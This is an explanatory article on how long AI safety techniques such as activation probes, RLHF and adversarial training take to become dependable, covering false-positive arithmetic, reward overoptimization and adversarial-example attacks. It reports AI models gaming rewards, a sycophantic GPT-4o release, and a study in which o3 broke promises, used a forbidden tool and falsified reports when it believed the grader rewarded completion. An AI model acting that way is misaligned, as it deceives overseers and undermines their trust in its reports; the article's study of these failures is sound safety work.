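# How long AI safety techniques take to go from first demonstration to dependable use

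## When does a safety technique count as dependable?

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Researchers usually publish a technique once they have shown that it works on one model and one set of test cases. If a company then adopts it, the technique has to handle millions of requests a day, including some from people trying to get around it. The time from first demonstration to dependable use depends on which events mark the start and end, and especially on what counts as dependable.

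### How a model becomes a product

Most of these techniques apply to large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of these models into stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds vast amounts of text through a neural network and adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its errors. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training adjusts the weights again, using example answers and rewards for good outputs. The developer then builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The company's computers run the model afresh for every request, so any extra computation per request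 is repeated millions of times.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the same series of reports, sorts safety techniques by which of three places along this path they act on. Training on human feedback and adversarial training (attacking one's own model and training it to resist) change the model's weights. Safety filters and activation probes work in the running system. A filter checks the text of requests and answers, while a probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A watermark is a faint pattern in a text or image that lets software recognise it as AI-made after it has left the system.

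Where a technique operates affects how quickly a company can fix a fault in it. The company can replace a filter without changing the model, but it has to train the model further to change behavior learned in training. Nobody can repair the watermark in a text that is already in circulation.

### Three milestones and two lags

A technique's *first demonstration* is the first published result showing that it works on some system, however small. Its *first production use* is the first time it runs in a product that outside users can reach, or shapes one, as training methods do. *Dependable use* begins when the technique stays within a stated failure rate under real traffic and attack, even as models change. The *adoption lag* is the time from first demonstration to first production use, and the *reliability lag* is the time from first production use to dependable use. If a technique is not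 yet dependable, its reliability lag has not ended.

The adoption lag for activation probes depends heavily on the starting date. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the simplest kind of probe to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it to study what the intermediate layers of a network represent. It also builds on 2025 work that tested probes as a way of detecting misuse that takes little compute. By January 2026, Google was running probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Counted from 2016, the lag is more than nine years, which measures how long the idea existed before anyone put it to this use. Counted from the 2025 work, it is about a year at most, which measures how fast a company moved once the use was clear.

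The end date is just as hard to determine. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, so probes have no end date if the end date is when a technique becomes dependable.

### What engineers mean by dependable

Computer engineers settled most of the vocabulary long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The older one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", so a clean record is not enough without grounds for expecting it to continue. Under the newer one, a system counts as dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable".

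A dependable system can still fail, and Avižienis and colleagues hold that every system sometimes will. Its specification therefore needs to state how often and how badly it may fail, under which kinds of fault, and in what environment. These limits can be set wrongly. Avižienis and colleagues treat an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault in the specification, because it raises the project's costs and can cause it to fail. Their example is AAS, an American air-traffic control project whose original terms allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes.

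Under this account, a dependable AI safety technique needs a stated failure rate and evidence that the rate holds in the environment where the product runs. The rate must also hold under deliberate attack, since the account's list of faults includes malicious ones. The technique must also withstand modification and repair, a property called maintainability. Cost is a separate heading in the account, but it belongs with the other requirements here because a company can switch off a safeguard that it finds too expensive.

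### False alarms when harm is rare

Avižienis and colleagues note that a mechanism for detecting failures can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. For a detector of harmful requests, a false alarm is a harmless request that it flags, called a *false positive*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, and *recall* is the share of harmful requests that it flags. The people who deal with the flags mostly care about *precision*, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, which is the share of all requests that are harmful.

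Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the remaining 9,999,900 requests, it raises about 5,000 false alarms. Of roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are right, or under 2%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

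When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too. The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful, in 10 million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000,000 | 4,750,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |
| 8 in 100 | 800,000 | 760,000 | 4,600 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
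| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

The top row shows a balanced test set, in which half the examples are harmful. Researchers like such sets because a few thousand examples are enough for a fair estimate of recall. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, this detector would catch 950 of the harmful ones and raise, on average, half a false alarm. A paper could therefore truthfully report near-perfect precision for the detector, even though 98 in 100 of its flags would be wrong on the service above.

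A small test set also leaves too much uncertainty about the false-positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless examples, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 30,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, accounts for this uncertainty by using the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for both recall and false positives when it recomputes precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If only 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, the false-positive rate would also have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the flags to be right. Demonstrating that would take about 300,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

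The realistic row of the table depends on the harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misbehaviour before it happens, uses 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious requests in real deployments. Particular harms can be much rarer. According to heise online's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages (1 in 10,000) show signs of psychosis or mania. Requests for serious help with a weapon are presumably rarer still.

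Axelsson (2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%. He expected security staff to learn to ignore a system with so many false alarms, though his evidence came from industrial control rooms because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

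Low precision is sometimes acceptable, though. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, 5,000 extra checks in 10 million requests add little work. If it blocks the answer, one harmless request in 2,000 fails, which many companies could probably accept. If it suspends the user's account, 5,000 wrongful suspensions to stop 95 harmful requests would be hard to defend. Anyone who sets an acceptable false-positive rate therefore has to state what happens to users whose requests are flagged.

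### Measuring in real traffic

Most detectors give each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing detectors at the default threshold can mislead. On harmful requests, the paper's classifier and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1, a common summary of precision and recall, at 88.8% and 88.5%. The researchers then set each threshold so that at most 5% of harmless requests would be flagged. Their classifier still caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, while DeepSeek's model caught 46.6%. Scores from models that reason before giving a verdict tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold removes many correct flags along with the wrong ones. Even the 5% limit, which suits a team reviewing a sample of logs, would mean 500,000 false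 alarms in the 10-million-request example.

Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose thresholds using their own conversations, because false-positive rates in production may differ from those on the benchmark. This usually happens because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a method was built and tested on and the data it is used on. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, which are common enough in production to matter. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this problem, however many were used.

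An operator can estimate false positives from real traffic by having people check the flags. Recall is much harder to estimate. In the worked example, the detector misses five harmful requests among almost 10 million unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged requests at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding even one of the five. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) treats measuring such rare events as a problem in its own right. In practice, developers estimate recall on attacks they have written or collected themselves, so the estimate again depends on whether real attacks resemble those.

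Measured error rates also depend on who decides what is harmful. Ovalle and colleagues labelled much of their training data with a panel of language models, then compared a sample of the labels with the majority view of three human annotators. The two agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Such disagreements are probably concentrated in borderline cases, but a claimed false-positive rate of 0.05% means little if the labels used to measure it are this uncertain.

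### Attackers, costs and the next model

Real traffic includes people who study the defence and design attacks to beat it. These are called *adaptive attacks*, and a failure rate measured on ordinary requests, or on last year's attacks, doesn't apply to them. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt can get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a detector, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Someone who learns from each refusal should do better. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, given ten tries. Anyone reporting a failure rate should therefore state how many attempts it allows and what the attacker knows.

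Safety methods add computation to running a model, called *overhead*, and the expense limits how much protection a company will run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Detection systems with high recall also often refuse harmless queries and slow down responses, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of current practice from an industry body of AI developers. A detector that meets its recall target in a paper can therefore still be too slow, or refuse too many harmless queries, for a company to keep using it.

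The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model, because the new version's activations differ from the old one's. Retraining is often quick, but it takes longer to recheck the failure rate on new traffic and against attackers who now have a new model to study. Avižienis and colleagues class this kind of maintenance as development rather than routine use. That seems right for a safety technique, because the evidence that it was dependable came from the previous model.

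## How long did training on human feedback take?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in June 2017 that this works with modern neural networks. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way. The adoption lag was therefore about five and a half years, though other defensible dates shorten it to as little as sixteen months. The reliability lag has probably not ended, because twice since 2025 OpenAI has had to remove a habit that a badly chosen reward had put into its products.

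### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and has its weights adjusted to make high-reward behavior more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful refusal, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to produce the reward. Developers normally start with a model they have already trained on example answers written by people.

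They then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a paid rater (a labeller) picks the best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first tried asking labellers for marks from 1 to 10 (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019), but two good labellers would use the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the model changed.

Next, the developer trains a *reward model* on the choices. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for answer *y* to prompt *x*. Suppose a labeller preferred answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₀. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the average over all comparisons of

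−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₀) )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeller will pick *y*₁. If *y*₁ scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the labeller did pick *y*₁, and 2.13 if the labeller picked the other answer, so confident mistakes cost the most. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

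Finally, the developer trains the language model to score well, while charging it for drifting away from the model it started as. The reward for an answer is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gives to it. An answer that the original model would rarely have written therefore loses points. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from settling on a few stock outputs and to keep its answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on.

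Ziegler and colleagues also state that the model that maximises this reward would give each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*/β). Real training only approaches that optimum, but the formula shows how much depends on β. With β = 0.1, their value for news summaries, one extra point of score would multiply an answer's odds against another answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even if the point came from a mistake in the reward model. When they rewarded cheerful text without the penalty, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily!"

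### From Atari games to GPT-3

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) followed the same basic approach to learning from comparisons as work from 2012 and 2014. The earlier work had handled control problems with four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 paper covered simulated robots with dozens, as well as Atari games. A contractor watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Between half an hour and five hours of these comparisons was enough to teach most of the tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula.

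"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" mainly showed that training on human feedback was affordable. Reinforcement learning on an Atari game takes thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could pay people to judge. Because a reward model did most of the judging, people only had to look at less than 1% of what the system did.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language in September 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). With 5,000 comparisons, they taught it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. They also trained it to summarise. After 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences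 from the source, and labellers slightly preferred the even cruder method of copying the first three sentences. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick for a hurried labeller to check, and the labellers had not been told to penalise copying.

The same paper describes a well-known bug. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the model for text that labellers disliked. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and with both reversed the model still wrote fluent English. Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, similar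 to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for their mixed results. They had collected labels while the model trained, and poor labellers often went unnoticed until their choices were already in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, collected labels in large batches instead. They also gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. They gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned from examples. The project took thousands of hours of labelling and, for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, about 320 GPU-days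 of reinforcement learning.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summarising to the wide range of tasks that customers ask for. They used it to train GPT-3 on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's website for trying out its models. Forty contractors supplied the judgements. The training set held about 13,000 prompts for example answers, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when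 the prompt asked for respectful language, but two standard tests of bias showed no significant improvement.

The first version also did worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks, a loss known as an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of this loss. This mattered because companies are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at things people care about, as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) points out. OpenAI already had GPT-3, and the extra training took under 2% of the computation and data used in pre-training. It produced both safety improvements and a product that OpenAI's labellers clearly preferred.

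### Which release counts as first production use?

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. According to the same announcement, the models had already been in beta for more than a year, and a footnote dates an earlier deployed version to January 2021. If these dates are accurate, the adoption lag is a year shorter than the January 2022 date suggests.

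However, Ouyang and colleagues mention that the earlier beta models had learned only from demonstrations, which are example answers written by people. This was ordinary supervised training, with no comparisons and no reward model.

Even the January 2022 models did not use the method in the paper. OpenAI noted that they were trained on the same human feedback data but with a "slightly different training method". Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with labellers, reported in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* that OpenAI had trained davinci-002, another model of that generation, to imitate human demonstrations and those of the model's own answers that people had scored highly. This training did not include reinforcement learning. The next model, davinci-003, was the first in that series to use the full method. It came out in the last days of November 2022, the same week as ChatGPT.

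| Release by OpenAI | What the training used | Time since June 2017 (games and robots) | Time since September 2019 (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021, beta models | Human demonstrations | 3 years 7 months | 1 year 4 months |
| January 2022, InstructGPT as default | Demonstrations and highly rated model answers | 4 years 7 months | 2 years 4 months |
| November 2022, davinci-003 and ChatGPT | Reward model and reinforcement learning | 5 years 5 months | 3 years 2 months |

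The bottom row is the fairest for RLHF as the papers define it. Which column to use depends on the question. Counting from 2017 shows how long the idea took to reach the public. There was no general-purpose language model to apply it to in 2017, so the three years from 2019 are a better guide to how long the remaining work took once there was one. A good part of that work went into labelling, which the 2017 paper had made look easy.

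### Too much of a good score

A reward model only estimates what people want, and a model trained hard enough against it will learn to exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained a series of summarisation models against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. As the penalties weakened, the summaries got better and then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

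Mapping that curve properly would have taken a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose verdicts counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score then showed what was happening to true quality. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* as constants fitted to the data, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

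*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). At e times that distance (about 2.7 times), the whole gain has disappeared, and beyond it the model is worse than before training began. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*), for a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. They fitted the formula to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance.

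In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and the model's true quality at any given distance was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons on the new model's answers and retraining the reward model should help. They calculate, under assumptions they describe as simplifying, that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds adds *bd* log *k* to the final score. But each round requires paying for new human labels.

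These curves have held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to newer methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, so overoptimization occurs in those methods too. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but did not identify an explicit law for it. A developer therefore can't look up in advance how much optimization a given set of labels will support before results get worse.

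### Raters who disagree, and raters who agree on the wrong thing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve also doesn't account for how human labels can differ from what people really want, because their gold model was right by definition.

Part of the difference comes from noise in raters' answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In 2019, when the task was to choose the best of four summaries or story continuations, two of the researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller about 40%, where chance would give 25%. By 2020, labellers choosing between two summaries agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Closer supervision surely helped, but the figures for the two years aren't directly comparable, because chance gives 50% agreement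 when there are only two options.

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't correct errors that most raters share, such as those behind the copied summaries of 2019. In the 2017 project, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned only to look as if it were grasping it, and this satisfied the people watching. Reward models can also add biases of their own. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then examined the edits that also made the summaries shorter. Human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time because it had learned to favour length.

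Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did, which is some reassurance, but both groups could overlook the same faults. A labeller who lacks the time or knowledge to check an answer may well prefer one that flatters them or confirms a mistaken belief over a correct one.

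### What has gone wrong in products

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May the company said that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

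Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the model. A trial that asks whether users like the answers misses much the same faults as a reward based on whether users like them, so it was unlikely to expose the sycophancy.

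A less serious problem a year later took longer to solve. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but the company didn't find this alarming. The mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, and an analysis of traffic traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

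During training, OpenAI had used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but the model's use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured answers with goblins, some of the model's answers were used as examples in later supervised training, and the model became even more likely to mention goblins.

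OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it was released with the same habit. For its coding tool Codex, the company resorted to a written instruction not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported.

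OpenAI does not say whether human raters had any part in the Nerdy reward, so the model's habit of mentioning goblins may not be evidence against human feedback itself. It is evidence about the other half of RLHF, optimising a model against a learned or designed score. The habit was harmless, but it spread beyond the setting that rewarded it and persisted in the next model. People noticed it because goblins are an odd thing to mention. I expect that a habit such as slightly overstating confidence would be much harder to notice.

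### Does the model want the right thing or the reward?

In both cases the reward favoured something the company didn't want. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and to aim for that, whatever it is. Such a model would behave well whenever the grader rewarded good behaviour, so developers could not use ordinary tests to distinguish it from a model that had learned what they intended.

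Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a partly trained model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. Putting the claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

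Both copies then faced the same situation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The researchers tried this on an early and a late stage of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3:

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
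|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern, as did a larger set of experiments on style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four stages of the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others, the results changed comparatively little.

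There is reason for caution because the evidence for a trend comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues did test the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

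This run trained for capabilities, with an automatic grader and no safety training. These were therefore not the models that OpenAI released, and the rewards did not come from people's preferences, so the result is indirect evidence about RLHF. The reasoning still applies to RLHF, since a reward model is also a grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they did not test this.

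### Is it dependable yet?

It is easy to argue that RLHF has been a success. Every major assistant uses it or a descendant, including variants in which an AI writes the feedback or the developer skips the reward model. GPT-3 needed careful prompting to give useful answers, but RLHF made chatbots that hundreds of millions of people could use without instruction. The InstructGPT paper reported large improvements, which labellers from outside the training group also saw. RLHF's public failures have been fairly mild. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic update within three days, and the goblin problem harmed nobody. A method that has run at this scale for four years with faults of this size is arguably about as dependable as complex software usually gets.

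I don't think that is enough, because it mostly measures usefulness, and safety was a smaller part of the original result. InstructGPT still invented material in a fifth of the cases where it should have added nothing. OpenAI warned that models which follow instructions better may also be easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem. None of the work above sets a maximum failure rate for RLHF, whether for sycophancy, fabrication or anything else, so there is no standard for calling it dependable in the sense used here.

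Training on human feedback also has a weak record across model changes. Each new model brings new rewards and new data, and users and the company's own staff found the faults in use after the planned tests had missed them. The sycophancy episode was short because the fault was obvious. The goblin problem took about five months from the first investigation to a published explanation, even though OpenAI had both the data and the source of the fault.

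A developer could easily set a limit on how often a model shows one fault, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. The hardest part is measuring that rate with a method that doesn't share the reward's blind spots. If Højmark and colleagues are right about where training is heading, this will get harder, because a model that optimizes for the grader's score will also do well on any test it treats as a grader.

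## How far has adversarial training come in more than a decade?

Google researchers showed in December 2014 that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself, makes a small image-reading network much harder to fool. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had used the method to protect its web-browsing assistant from malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. The adoption lag was at most eleven years. Attacks fail far more often against the models of late 2026 than against those of a year earlier, but persistent attackers still succeed, so the reliability lag has not ended.

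### Changes too small to see

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs a label such as "frog". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice can change its label. They chose a wrong label and had a computer search for the smallest change to the picture that would produce it. The search succeeded on every picture and every network they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of photographs "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

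Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after the researchers added so much noise that people could barely read them. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training pictures, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

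Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to simple arithmetic. A network does much of its work by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Suppose a picture has *n* pixels, the weights have average size *m*, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker can shift the total by ε*mn* by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering the others. With 784 pixels, weights of size 1 and changes of 0.01, the shift is 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.28.

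This suggested a much faster attack. The attacker calculates how the network's loss would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the loss larger:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original picture, *x*′ is the altered one, and ∇*L* is the gradient, the list of those responses. One gradient calculation per picture replaced the slow search of 2013, so it became practical to generate new attacks on the network throughout training.

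In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits altered to fool it. Without this training, the same kind of network misread about 1% of ordinary digits and 89.4% of altered ones. Adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits to 17.9% and slightly improved the network's reading of ordinary digits. Training with random noise instead left the error rate on altered digits between 86% and 91%. Szegedy's group had also trained on adversarial examples in 2013 but reported an improvement only on ordinary digits, so 2014 is the better date for the first demonstration.

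### Training against the worst case

The 17.9% figure came from testing the network with the same one-step attack that had trained it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a more demanding goal, which they wrote as a min-max objective:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The average is over pictures *x* with correct labels *y*. The set *S* contains every change δ that the attacker may make, and θ stands for the network's weights. The inner part searches for the change that produces the largest loss, and the outer part searches for weights that keep that loss small.

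Mądry and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the attacker could change each number by up to 8. One training step on a picture of a frog goes as follows:

1. Change each number at random by up to 8.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss for the label "frog", and move it by 2 in that direction.
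3. Pull back any number that is now more than 8 away from its original value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has gone through seven rounds.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network is more likely to label the altered picture "frog".

By the next time the frog comes up, the weights have changed, so the attack has to start again.

If the worst-case loss were small, no allowed change could fool the network. Nobody can check every change, so researchers estimate the worst case by attacking the network. To test how good this estimate was, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of pictures and ran the attack on each from 100,000 random starting points. The losses it reached were all similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

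The trained network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures it labelled correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the one-step attack of 2014, 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% against a twenty-step version. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points. Networks trained only on one-step attacks did much worse and had no resistance to the multi-step attack when the allowed changes were large.

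### What the extra robustness costs

Adversarial training raised the error rate on normal test pictures to 12.7%, from 4.8% for an ordinary network of the same design. It also took roughly eight times as much computation, because it ran seven attack steps before each adjustment of the weights.

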